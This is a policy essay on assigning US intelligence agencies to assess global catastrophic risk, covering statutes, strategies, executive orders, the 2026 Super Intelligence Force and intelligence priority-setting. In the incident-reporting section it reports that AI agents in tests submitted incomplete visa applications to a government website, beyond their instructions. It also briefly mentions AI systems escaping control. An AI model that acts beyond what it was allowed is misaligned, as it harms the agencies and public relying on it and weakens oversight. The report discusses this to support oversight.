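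Intelligence officials can still take part in some ways. The U.S. Code requires the homeland security secretary and the FEMA administrator to coordinate with representatives of the national security adviser, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the FBI director, among many others. The FBI belongs to the intelligence community, and so do parts of the departments of State, Defense, Energy, the Treasury and Homeland Security itself. The list ends with any other "stakeholders" whom the secretary and administrator consider appropriate. They could therefore invite the DNI, but the law doesn't require them to do so or require the DNI to contribute.

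Neither text explains the change, but the way Congress divides its work was probably one influence. The bill went to the Senate's homeland security committee, and the report required by the enacted law goes to committees that oversee homeland security, infrastructure and the armed forces, which have more say over FEMA than over the DNI. The bill's supporters had also argued for it largely on grounds of preparedness. Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Mike Rogers, who had chaired the House intelligence committee, supported it in *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security* (2022). They urged officials to listen to the intelligence community and quoted *Global Trends* on runaway AI and engineered pandemics. But they described using the assessment to review plans for keeping the government running after a disaster, from bunkers to emergency communications,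 and FEMA is a sensible place for that work.

They also pointed out that several agencies already worked on parts of the subject. The health department prepared for pandemics, NASA tracked asteroids, and the State Department worked on arms control, but nobody had compared these dangers across the whole government. This is a good argument for a single assessment, which the 2022 Act produced, but a weaker argument for leaving out the DNI, whose job includes combining what separate agencies know.

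### The 2024 assessment

The homeland security department and FEMA asked a research centre that RAND runs for the department to do the analysis. Congress had set a deadline of December 2023, but RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), a newsletter dated 31 October, announced the report as new about ten months after the deadline. Congress may have received something earlier, and RAND described its work as informing FEMA's response to the Act. The delay still shows that a statutory deadline can do little by itself to get work finished on time.

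*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers the six risks that the Act gives as examples, but narrows emerging technology to AI. For each risk, it estimates likelihood and consequences where this was judged feasible, describes what drives the risk and how uncertain it is, and assesses whether it will change over the next decade. It also considers ways to prevent the event or limit its effects.

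The Act requires expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately. The report's summary, however, gives no cumulative estimate, and the methods chapter includes a section headed "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". The figures the report does give show that the researchers had reason to be wary of probabilities.

Natural hazards have long records. A supereruption occurs about once every 15,000 years, a chance of roughly 0.2% over 30 years. An asteroid about three kilometres across, large enough to devastate the planet, hits about once every ten million years, or about three chances in a million over the same period. Published estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. Willis and colleagues call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and give no number. Adding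 a 0.2% risk to a range that wide would not give a useful total.

They link the overall growth in risk to human activity, and trace the changes to the pace of technology, the maturity of international governance, failures of human development that make societies less stable, and interactions between hazards. AI is an example of such interaction, since it could make a nuclear war or a pandemic more likely as well as being a danger in itself. They put the chance of warming above 4°C at less than 1%, though such warming could be catastrophic. *Too Hot to Handle*, written by officers, would give less weight to the middle of the range, because it calls for planners to concentrate on the worst plausible cases.

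The report shows little sign of relying heavily on secret intelligence. It is approved for unlimited public release, so it contains no classified material, though the researchers could have seen some. The acknowledgements thank named people at the homeland security department, FEMA, the health department, Harvard and RAND, but nobody identified as being from the DNI's office or the CIA. The summary recommends regular risk assessments, more research, better planning and international cooperation, and assigns none of this work to intelligence agencies.

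The researchers found good evidence on asteroids and natural pandemics but little on engineered pathogens, where secret intelligence collection might fill some of the gap. The evidence on AI was also poor, but much of what is missing concerns how future systems will behave, which no government knows. A better statute would probably have asked the DNI for a classified contribution on engineered pandemics, nuclear war and the misuse of AI, and left volcanoes to the Geological Survey.

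The ten-year interval between assessments is another weakness, with the next one due in December 2033. Such a long interval suits asteroids, but Willis and colleagues note that human decisions can change the risk of nuclear war rapidly. The Act does ask for proposals on how to assess these risks "on an ongoing basis" and for any legislation that would help. Homeland security officials could have used either request to ask Congress for regular intelligence support, and they could still do so before 2033.

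## Assigning the task by strategic guidance and executive order

A president who wants intelligence support on catastrophic risk before 2033 can order it without waiting for Congress. Presidents direct the intelligence agencies through strategies, executive orders and memoranda, some of them secret. Donald Trump used these powers on AI several times in 2026, and in October he put the DNI in charge of a task force on it. These documents vary widely in how binding they are.

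### From the president's strategy to an agency's plan

US guidance starts with the National Security Strategy, in which the president describes the country's interests, the main dangers to them and how the government should respond. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) then writes a National Intelligence Strategy, which turns those aims into goals for the 18 agencies and offices of the intelligence community. President Biden's DNI, Avril Haines, wrote in the *2023 National Intelligence Strategy* that it would serve as the community's "direction for the next four years" in supporting the president's priorities. Agency heads run their own missions and budgets within that direction.

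A subject can be dropped at any stage without anyone refusing an order. Suppose a president's strategy contains a sentence on engineered pandemics. The DNI might turn it into a goal of hiring more biologists. The priorities framework then ranks the subject against others, such as Chinese missiles, and an agency head decides whether the next vacancy goes to a virologist or a Mandarin linguist. Nine of the 18 organisations also take guidance from an under secretary of defense, whose needs may be more immediate.

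The guidance can also arrive late. DNIs published the strategies due in 2017 and 2021 two years behind schedule, in 2019 and 2023.

### What the 2019 and 2023 strategies asked for

*The National Intelligence Strategy of the United States of America*, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in 2019, set seven objectives for the agencies' intelligence work. Four concerned specific subjects: cyber threats, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and foreign espionage. On weapons, Dan Coats, the director at the time, warned that many adversaries were seeking the means to inflict "catastrophic damage to U.S. interests". This threat is narrower than global catastrophic risk, because it covers only damage that an adversary does to one country.

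Coats mentioned infectious disease outbreaks only in passing, as one of several pressures on places already struggling with migration. Covid-19 emerged at the end of the same year. He treated AI mainly as a way for adversaries to improve their military and intelligence capabilities, and said advances in biotechnology could threaten American security if countries did not agree on ethical standards for them.

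Another of the seven objectives, "anticipatory intelligence", would have been more useful to an analyst who wanted to study extinction. It meant looking for new trends and "underappreciated developments", and Coats told the agencies to report on threats "in areas of limited customer focus". The customers are the officials who read intelligence, so the agencies were to tell them about dangers they had not asked about. An analyst could have cited this instruction in defence of an unrequested paper on engineered pathogens. But Coats also told the agencies to remove "cultural, technological, human capital, and other barriers" to making such work routine, which suggests that it was not yet routine in 2019.

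Haines devoted one goal of the 2023 strategy to transnational dangers. It covered climate change, "new and recurring diseases" and "emerging and disruptive technologies", along with drug trafficking, financial crises, supply chains and corruption. She committed the agencies to improving early warning of such threats, recruiting experts in biosecurity and public health, and learning to model how one crisis might set off others. Under a separate goal on resilience, the agencies were to stay focused on "the most important long-term threats" during pandemics, cyberattacks and other crises.

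Most of this would belong in a mandate on global catastrophic risk. But the strategy does not use the words "existential", "extinction" or "catastrophic", and its list is so varied that an agency could pursue the goal by hiring more specialists in drug trafficking. Haines set no staffing level or date and named no office to do the work. Under the five-part test, the agencies had a loosely worded duty with very little support.

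The strategy also never mentions nuclear weapons, but that does not suggest American agencies have stopped watching Russia's missiles. A long-established subject doesn't need a mention because it already has staff, satellites and officials who demand reports. A newer subject, such as loss of control over AI, has few of these, so a mention matters more. A manager could at least cite it when asking for more analysts.

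### The next strategy and the 2026 threat assessment

*Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order* (Bick and Potter, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was still completing its own intelligence strategy in February 2026. That strategy had to fit the 2025 National Security Strategy, which criticised earlier ones for trying to cover too much and held that not every worthy cause could be a focus of American strategy. Advocates of work on extinction risks could reply that survival is the most basic national interest, but they would still be asking for an addition to a list that the president wanted to shorten.

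Bick and Potter's own advice was mostly about rival states. They wanted analysts to take foreign leaders' public statements more seriously, study how conflicts in different regions affect one another, and consider how long each government thinks it has to act. They also wanted agencies to map the networks of companies, investors and researchers behind new technology, because private firms and universities now drive much of the progress in AI and biotechnology. Their example was DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese AI model whose performance in January 2025 the United States had not anticipated. They proposed the mapping for competitive reasons, but it would also help analysts learn which foreign laboratories were taking dangerous risks.

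The president's strategy also affects what the agencies tell the public. The DNI at the time said the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment followed the structure of that strategy. This makes the assessment easier for the White House to use, but a danger the president left out may get no heading of its own, even though members of Congress might read the assessment partly to learn what he had missed.

### Executive orders

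An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It needs no vote, can take effect the day the president signs it, and binds agencies as long as it stays within the Constitution and existing law.

Executive Order 14086, which Biden signed in October 2022, permits intelligence work on catastrophic risks but does not require it. The order lists twelve purposes for which agencies may collect signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other electronic signals. One is to understand transnational threats to global security, and the examples include ecological change, public health risks, humanitarian threats and political instability. Another concerns weapons of mass destruction. An analyst who wanted intercepts about a suspicious outbreak abroad could probably rely on either purpose. The examples of transnational threats do not include AI,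 but the list is not exhaustive, so an agency could argue that a foreign AI system escaping control also qualifies.

The president may add purposes to the list as dangers change, and may keep an addition secret if publishing it would put national security at risk.

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, is more specific. It recommends that intelligence agencies prioritise collecting and sharing intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects (those building the most capable systems) that may have national security implications. It recommends that they do this with the Energy Department, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and White House staff. The plan also recommends regularly comparing how far US and rival national security organisations have adopted AI.

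Collectors could use the first recommendation to study safety practices inside a Chinese laboratory, since an accident there could affect American security, but they could also satisfy it by counting chips and comparing test scores. The plan covers only foreign projects, although American companies build many of the most capable systems. Its recommendations are also easier for an agency to postpone than an order would be.

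Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, a firmer assignment in June 2026. He signed an executive order asking AI developers to let the government examine their most powerful models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, but the order relies on the NSA to run classified tests that determine which models qualify for review, according to SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026).

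The order names the NSA and assigns it a task. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that Trump was apparently reacting to the cybersecurity risks of the newest models. The NSA therefore has an explicit duty concerning a danger that could contribute to a global catastrophe, but apparently no mandate on catastrophe itself. The tests could still produce useful evidence, because a model that can break into well-defended computers is also harder to contain.

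Days later Trump sent the national security agencies a memo ordering them to adopt AI faster. FedAgent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* reports that the memo also revoked some of Biden's provisions, which the administration regarded as barriers. This order is compatible with the earlier instruction, but both require the same scarce engineers. An agency head who reads both may well conclude that the president will notice slow adoption sooner than inadequate testing.

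Formal tasks also don't fully show who has influence. Neither document assigns a task to the vice president's office, according to horizonlaunchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, yet JD Vance questioned the heads of AI companies about the security of their models in April 2026, before either document existed.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 in a social media post, which RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026) reproduces. He gave it the job of coordinating federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", protecting Americans' interests and improving their lives. It would also coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

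The "intelligence" in the name refers to AI, not espionage. Five days earlier, Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in many official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The term therefore covers ordinary chatbots as well as any future system that outperforms people at everything.

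Jay Clayton, who became DNI on 3 August, leads the Force. He is a lawyer and former federal prosecutor who also chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the Force would have.

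The Force's charter became public through the press. According to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian account of POLITICO's reporting, the Force is to propose ways for government and industry to prepare for AI-related threats to the country. It is also to write a report on AI risks that covers cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of excessive regulation. Its work includes finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, with particular attention to biosecurity and the water supply. Under the charter, the AI laboratories are ultimately responsible for the risks of their models.

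The members include officials from the NSA and the health department. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, advises on national security, and the investor David Sacks, Trump's previous AI coordinator, advises on technology. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Vance and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, as members.

The Force has 120 days to report. The period began on 15 October, when the Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), so the report is due around 12 February 2027. Wiles can extend the Force's term or move its functions to another agency.

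At that meeting the Force agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs. The council will examine cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last topic may include AI systems that escape human control, the possibility that McCallum raised at MI5, or it could cover little more than which company pays when a model causes damage.

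Much of the early work concerns incident reporting. The charter asks the Force to review how AI laboratories notify the government of security breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a reporting system to give early warning of such events, while Clayton and the national cyber director oversee work on a voluntary safety accord that AI companies signed in September. The Force's leaders warned companies against reporting incidents late, but the White House's account of the first meeting did not mention any discussion of new laws or rules.

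During tests between May and August 2026, AI agents developed by Anthropic submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton calls incident reporting a central priority and cites the case as a reason to consider making reports compulsory. A record of minor failures like these could help with strategic warning, because analysts could see whether systems were exceeding their instructions more often or more seriously before a catastrophe occurred. Reports from the companies would also give the government information about American laboratories that intelligence agencies face limits on collecting.

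The Justice Department has since created its own task force. It announced the group on 5 November under a memorandum dated 13 October, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The group is the department's main contact with Clayton's Force and includes representatives of the FBI. Its stated concerns are the misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and companies, and protecting America's lead.

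### A duty for the agencies, or a second job for their head

The Force does best on the accountability part of the test. Its leaders must report to the president by a known date, which is more than MI5 has publicly promised for its AI centre. The president compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, so it obviously ranks high with him, but this has not led to any publicly reported change in intelligence priorities. Press accounts of the charter give no budget or staff numbers, and STL.News, citing Reuters, says the Force will look at improving the government's response under existing authorities. The duty part of the test is difficult because the Force's leaders have clearly been given a duty, but the agencies may not have been.

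The case that the agencies have a new duty rests on Clayton's position. Trump chose the official who sets intelligence priorities, rather than a technology adviser, to lead the Force. Its members include the NSA, its charter concerns threats to the country, and a decent assessment of biosecurity would need the agencies' knowledge of foreign weapons programmes. Clayton can also turn any question the Force raises into an intelligence requirement. WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that when senators asked him about AI at his confirmation hearing, he said that if something is both an opportunity and a threat, "you better get your arms around it". On this view, a separate order to the agencies would be a formality.

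The tasks themselves are the first reason to see this as a second job for Clayton, separate from his work as DNI. A Pentagon technology official is building the reporting system, science advisers are writing the risk report, and the companies are supposed to supply the information. Two of the four leaders normally work on consumer protection and the federal workforce. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, describes Clayton as taking charge of broad domestic discussions on technology and economic policy, which a DNI does not normally do. Clayton has pointed to risk management at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as models. Trump gave the job to Clayton by name as well as by title, and the agencies could be left with nothing if Wiles moves the Force's functions elsewhere in February.

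The second interpretation fits the public record better. The specific tasks reported so far all belong to the Force's leaders, outside advisers or other departments, and none requires the CIA or the NSA to collect or assess anything new. The June order on testing models gave the NSA a clearer duty than the Force has. Clayton could already have assigned the agencies new work in a classified instruction. If not, the February report will be the best chance to assign it, provided the report specifies which agencies should assess AI risks, how often, and for whom. Even then, the mandate would cover only AI and the dangers it worsens, so nuclear war and natural pandemics would depend on other guidance.

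Clayton's second job could also interfere with his work as DNI. Trump's announcement put American leadership in AI ahead of protection, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". As DNI, he may one day have to tell the president that racing ahead is the greater danger, and he would then be judging a policy he had helped to run. But a DNI with regular access to the president on AI could at least deliver that warning easily.

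### How long executive guidance lasts

Executive action is fast. The Force held its first official meeting eleven days after Trump announced it. The bill behind the 2022 Act took six months to become law, which is quick for Congress, and lost its intelligence provisions in the process. An order can also specify details that legislators usually avoid, such as which agency runs a particular classified test, and the president can amend the order within weeks if the test turns out to measure the wrong thing.

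A president can assign the task quickly through strategic guidance or an executive order, but a successor can undo it just as quickly. Biden signed a long executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, similarly complained that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. A new president can also change course without revoking anything, by publishing a different National Security Strategy, which the next intelligence strategy will follow.

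Some orders do last. Executive Order 12333 has stayed in force, with amendments, since Ronald Reagan signed it in 1981, because the agencies have built their procedures around it. The European Union relies on the safeguards in Executive Order 14086 when it allows companies to send personal data to the United States, so a president who revoked that order could disrupt a great deal of trade. An order on catastrophic risk would start with neither advantage. Its best chance of lasting would be to produce something others depend on, such as a yearly assessment that health officials use to decide which vaccines to stockpile.

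Trump's term ends in January 2029, a little over two years after the Force's first meeting. That is enough time to test several generations of AI models and write a serious assessment of engineered pandemics, but probably not to train a specialist in both biology and intelligence analysis. Such a specialist would also have to decide whether to build a career on a subject that the next president might drop.

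## Ranking the risks among national intelligence priorities

A mandate on catastrophic risk would probably change little unless it was reflected in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework (NIPF). The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* calls the framework "perhaps the single most important administrative tool" for managing American intelligence. ODNI's *The NIS at a Glance* explains that agencies learned the relative importance of the 2019 intelligence strategy's objectives from the framework. If engineered pandemics had a firm place in it, a specialist could also build a career on the subject more safely.

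### From a proposal to a rank

Intelligence Community Directive 204, ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, contains the rules. John Ratcliffe, then DNI, signed the latest public version, a five-page document, on 7 January 2021.

The president and the national security adviser choose the top-tier priorities. President Biden set out the procedure in a July 2022 memorandum, *The President's Intelligence Priorities*. A committee of deputy department heads must meet at least every two years to update the president's list and recommend it for approval. If the deputies cannot agree, the department heads try to resolve the disagreement, and the president decides anything they cannot. Biden addressed the memorandum to the heads of the Treasury, Commerce and Energy departments, among others, but not to the health secretary, although the country was in the third year of a pandemic. He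 did, however, direct ODNI to involve other departments that need intelligence in the more detailed ranking.

That ranking begins with proposed subjects, which can come from cabinet-level officials who need intelligence or from the heads of the intelligence agencies. National Intelligence Managers, senior officials who each oversee a region or theme for the DNI, also propose subjects, as do functional managers, who each oversee one method of collecting intelligence, such as intercepting communications.

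Every topic in the framework has an Intelligence Topic Expert, a senior official who settles disagreements between the proposals and recommends ranks. The DNI's deputy for mission integration appoints these experts and recommends priorities to the DNI, along with subjects that the agencies could give less attention. The DNI then approves the list. Only the DNI can change it afterwards, on the president's instructions, after a routine review or in response to new developments.

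Biden's memorandum also lets the DNI respond to emergencies by raising any item in the framework to Priority 1 for up to 180 days at a time, after consulting the national security adviser. This could quickly shift staff to a suspicious outbreak, but only if the framework already includes an item that covers it.

The ranks appear in a matrix. In ODNI's *Roles and Responsibilities for the National Intelligence Priorities Framework* (2007), an earlier version of the directive, the matrix set topics against the countries and non-state groups that each topic concerned. If it still does, biological weapons could rank first for one country and fourth for another. This layout suits dangers that come from a particular country or group. A supervolcano might be listed as a topic, but there is no obvious country or group to list it against, and the same is true of global catastrophic risk as a whole.

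Each priority has a code, which collectors use in their requirements and analysts in their research plans. Officials can then compare the agencies' work with the list. The link between priorities and spending is looser. Under the directive, priorities "inform" budgets and the allocation of staff, so an agency head who considers the list but spends the money elsewhere has not clearly broken a rule.

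ODNI reviews performance using the Library of National Intelligence, a central store of the reports that agencies issue. Functional managers tell the DNI by 1 July each year how well their method of collection is serving the priorities. The deputy for mission integration reports to the DNI annually on how the agencies have responded, and the DNI reports to the president. One passage of the directive describes the report to the president as covering national intelligence priorities in general, while another mentions only those "established directly by the President". On the second reading, a DNI could leave low-ranked subjects out of the report.

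The directive gives topic experts no guidance on weighing a likely small harm against an unlikely enormous one. It requires attention to the value of intelligence to American interests and to the damage if the priorities leaked. It also refers to the "most urgent and important" issues, but does not explain how to rank issues that are only one of the two. Engineered pandemics are plainly important, but someone would have to argue that they are urgent.

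### Whether the rules still apply, and what outsiders can see

The 2021 directive was probably still in force in mid-2026. ODNI's online list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, included it in April, under a notice that all such policies were being checked against presidential instructions. In July, the Federation of American Scientists' independent index, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, gave the January 2021 version as the latest. The index marks several other directives as rescinded or withdrawn, so it would probably have marked this one if the same had happened to it.

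The directive's legal basis is somewhat unclear, because the directive describes the NIPF as the system the president ordered in NSPD-26, which Biden revoked in his 2022 memorandum. The revocation had no practical effect at the time, since Biden also told ODNI to keep running the framework. But Trump may since have replaced Biden's memorandum, perhaps in secret, so the two-year review and the 180-day emergency power are less certain to remain in force than the directive itself.

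Ratcliffe's revision made two changes that matter for catastrophic risk. It introduced the topic experts, so each topic has a named person to lobby. It also provides for a version of the matrix that the United States can share with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Federation of American Scientists was more struck by Ratcliffe's removal of every reference to a 2014 presidential directive that limited signals intelligence. ODNI said that the limits still applied, but nobody explained the deletion.

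The procedure is public, but the ranks and the funding for each subject are secret. The DNI does disclose the total, and ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) lists a request of $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal year 2027. There are good reasons for the secrecy, since a foreign weapons laboratory could benefit from knowing that it ranked low. But the secrecy also prevents the public from finding out whether engineered pathogens are a separate topic.

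The published threat assessment is a poor substitute for the priority ranking itself. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) has headings for AI and weapons of mass destruction, which shows that analysts work on both. But it mainly covers threats over the next year, so a subject ranked high for its long-term importance could get only a paragraph, while a lower-ranked one could fill several pages because of recent events.

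### Priorities in the other Five Eyes countries

New Zealand publishes the subjects of its national security intelligence priorities. Versions of the list have included biosecurity and human health, climate change, and emerging technology, which cover three of the main routes to a global catastrophe. The public list doesn't rank the subjects or show how many people, if any, work on each one.

In Canada, the cabinet sets the priorities, and ministers pass them to the agencies as directions. Officials then break the priorities into more specific requirements. The government first published a version of the list in 2024. Senior ministers also choose the priorities in Australia, on the cabinet's National Security Committee, and in the United Kingdom, on the National Security Council, but both countries keep their lists secret.

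Britain does publish a different kind of ranking, the National Risk Register, which scores threats and natural hazards together by likelihood and impact and puts a pandemic among the most damaging. This method avoids the problem of the empty column because it can score an event that has no actor behind it. But the register is a guide for emergency planning and doesn't set tasks for MI6. Ministers could use it as a check by asking what intelligence work, if any, covers each of the worst risks on it.

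Openness like New Zealand's would help advocates in Washington more than another strategy document. If the DNI published only the topics, not the countries or ranks, Congress and outside scientists could see what was missing, while a foreign laboratory would learn very little. Agencies might object that even this list shows where they are not looking, which has some force for a narrow topic but hardly any for one as broad as pandemics.

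### How American priorities widened after the Cold War

Loch Johnson's *Intelligence Collection Priorities in an Age of Renewed Superpower Conflict* gives the fullest account of how new subjects joined the American list. Johnson, a political scientist who worked for the Aspin-Brown Commission during its 1995–96 review of the intelligence agencies, describes National Security Council meetings that sorted threats into tiers. Tier 0 was for wars in which American troops were fighting. Tier 1A covered the armed forces and intentions of the Soviet Union and China, and Tier 1B covered the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Lesser concerns went below, down to Tier 4, where he puts such matters as the political succession in Brazil or drug smuggling. His placements are illustrations and do not reproduce a real list.

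Tiers 0 to 2 attracted most of the resources. Johnson estimates that 80% to 85% of an annual intelligence budget of about $80 billion goes to military interests, partly because satellites are expensive and partly because the Pentagon houses the largest agencies. Nuclear war, an existential risk, has therefore ranked near the top all along. The United States has watched Soviet and Russian nuclear forces closely for decades, but that is different from studying how many people would starve after a nuclear war.

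After the Soviet Union collapsed, US intelligence agencies gave more attention to other subjects. The CIA set up an environmental centre under John Deutch, who became its director in 1995. Vice President Al Gore strongly backed the centre and kept raising the environment at meetings, though some generals groaned. He also persuaded President Clinton to declassify more than 800,000 satellite photographs for environmental scientists. Through a project called MEDEA, outside scientists advised the CIA and got access to its images. The project used about 1% of the satellites' collection capacity.

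Some of the people expected to collect this intelligence were skeptical. Scientists had linked eye damage in South American rabbits to the hole in the ozone layer, and one CIA operations officer asked Johnson whether he was expected to creep around Patagonia "counting the number of blind rabbits". James Clapper, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, had a more serious complaint. He told the commission that he would welcome the day when someone said what his agency could stop doing. Advocates of work on extinction will get a better hearing from a manager in Clapper's position if their proposal names something to drop.

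Health had more trouble than the environment in becoming an intelligence priority. Before Covid-19, Johnson writes, anyone who raised global epidemics at these meetings was a "lonely (and usually dismissed) voice", and the subject had no champion of Gore's standing. It gained ground through the military instead. In 1992 the Pentagon turned a small army medical unit into a disease surveillance group within the Defense Intelligence Agency, and in 2008 upgraded it to the National Center for Medical Intelligence. Its purpose was to protect troops posted to places with unfamiliar diseases. The centre warned early that the outbreak in China could become a pandemic, with help from informants' reports of unusual activity in hospital emergency rooms. It did so under a modest, narrowly military mandate, which is some evidence that a mandate need not mention "global catastrophic risk" to lead to useful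 work.

Johnson openly argues for a wider list, and much of his evidence comes from his own conversations, which other researchers cannot easily check. But it is hard to dispute the main pattern he describes, that subjects rose when a powerful person such as Gore pushed them or when disaster struck. After September 2001, counterterrorism outgrew the work on Russia, China and North Korea combined, then slipped to Tier 1B as tension with Moscow and Beijing returned. Intelligence Online's *Intel chief Tulsi Gabbard seeks fresh momentum from World Cup* (2026) reports a further shift towards drug trafficking and Latin America, largely at counterterrorism's expense. Only a few years earlier, Johnson had used drug smuggling as his example of a bottom-tier subject, so a low rank need not be permanent.

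### Subjects that everyone leaves to someone else

Most subjects never get a champion like Gore, and the agencies call the limited attention they give these subjects "global coverage." Kringen (2015), in *Keeping Watch on the World*, traces the idea to the mid-1990s. Clinton had ranked the country's intelligence needs in a 1995 directive, with crises and military operations first, threatening countries second, and transnational dangers such as terrorism third. Officials almost immediately began to ask who was responsible for everything he had not listed. In October 1996 the administration added global coverage, a promise to know something about the rest of the world and to send more people when a crisis broke out.

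No agency had to deliver a specific share of global coverage. Each weighed it against its own mission, in what John Kringen calls a "coalition of the willing", and he warns of an intelligence version of "the tragedy of the commons". That phrase originally described the overuse of a shared resource, whereas here the agencies contribute too little, which economists would usually call a free-rider problem. If the navy's intelligence office spends money on a basic understanding of a quiet country, every agency benefits when that country becomes important, but the navy's own admirals would notice spending on Chinese submarines at once. The quiet country can therefore go unwatched even if each office makes a sensible choice.

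The NIPF was supposed to improve matters, and Kringen thinks a system like it is necessary, but he judges that actual spending "only imperfectly models" the rankings. Low-ranked subjects lose informants and intercepts first, so their analysts fall back on embassy reports and published material. With few colleagues to challenge them, these analysts also tend to stick to their existing views. Surprises are therefore most likely on the subjects the agencies have examined least.

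Kringen was writing mainly about low-priority countries. Global catastrophic risks are in one way more easily neglected, because responsibility for them can be split among several offices. A low-priority country usually has an analyst assigned to it, even if that person also covers five of its neighbours. An engineered pandemic falls under several topics, including biological weapons, health, terrorism, emerging technology and each country with a capable laboratory. Suppose five offices each have enough staff for their eight most important subjects, and each ranks engineered pathogens ninth or tenth. All five can defend the decision, but nobody works on pathogens. If one office had handled the whole subject, it might have ranked it third.

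Topic experts don't solve this, because each ranks only within a topic. The DNI is responsible for the whole list, but signs off on hundreds of decisions and sees mainly what others recommend. The Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* notes that the law also requires the director to eliminate "unnecessary duplication of effort" among the agencies, which could make the problem worse. Five part-time pathogen analysts in five offices may look like duplication to an auditor. Cutting four and telling the fifth to cover the whole subject could be an improvement, but if every office agrees to a cut because it expects another to continue the work, no one will be left covering pathogens.

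The Cipher Brief's *DNI Day Two*, a June 2026 proposal for reforming ODNI, would give National Intelligence Managers real responsibility for coordinating priorities, collection, analysis, staffing and money. This would do little for catastrophic risk unless one manager were in charge of it, because managers assigned to regions and familiar threats would each still see only part of the problem.

The DNI could assign responsibility for such a risk in two ways. The first is to create a separate topic with its own code and expert, which makes responsibility clear but risks a dispute with the biological weapons staff over who covers what. The second is to keep the existing topics and add a second code to any report that bears on a global catastrophe. One official would then search for that code every few months and report what was missing. This option costs less, leaves specialists where they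 are, and would show fairly quickly whether there was much to find. But an official who can only read other people's reports cannot order new ones, so the DNI would also have to give that official a small share of collection.

### How a pathogen would go through the system

Suppose a military medical institute in a country that matters little to Washington has started altering an animal virus so that it spreads between people. This falls under the broad subject of foreign development of an engineered pandemic pathogen, which the framework at first covers only in pieces, under biological weapons and infectious disease.

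The health secretary proposes making the institute's work on dangerous pathogens a priority. The biological weapons expert objects that there is no sign of a weapon, and the disease expert replies that there is no outbreak. Both are right, so normally neither would cover the subject. Suppose the deputy for mission integration makes the weapons expert responsible for intelligence on all deliberate alteration of dangerous pathogens, whatever the purpose. That would cover the institute whether it is planning an attack, developing a vaccine or seeking a publication. An accident could start a pandemic in any of these cases.

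The expert then recommends a rank for each country, on a scale where 1 is highest. A hostile state with a record of secret weapons work might get a 2. Hostility alone might justify only a 4 for the country in the example, but the expert argues for a 2 because the institute there has poor safety equipment and a virus that may already spread through the air. The DNI agrees and takes one analyst and some satellite time from a conventional arms topic, whose own expert has agreed to give it less priority.

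The priority then becomes questions that somebody could answer:

- Has the institute shown that the altered virus passes between mammals?
- Who ordered the work, and can the army take it over?
- Have any staff fallen ill, and where did they go for treatment?
- Is the government buying vaccine for its soldiers against a disease that nobody has?

The last question is about intentions, and a purchase record might answer it more cheaply than an informant. Other answers could come from journals, construction visible from space, intercepted calls between the institute and the defence ministry, or a scientist willing to talk. Johnson notes that a reliable contact among a hospital's nurses or cleaners costs very little compared with a satellite. That contact could report a cluster of pneumonia cases among laboratory workers several days before any official did.

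A friendly neighbouring country may know more than the United States because, as Kringen notes, foreign services often watch their own regions more closely, though their interest can fade as their priorities change. He is also wary of relying on news reports to track disease. Research on media coverage found that reporting dropped at weekends and on holidays, and that stories about one disease could crowd out others. A lack of articles about pneumonia near the institute over a long holiday would therefore be almost no evidence that there was no outbreak.

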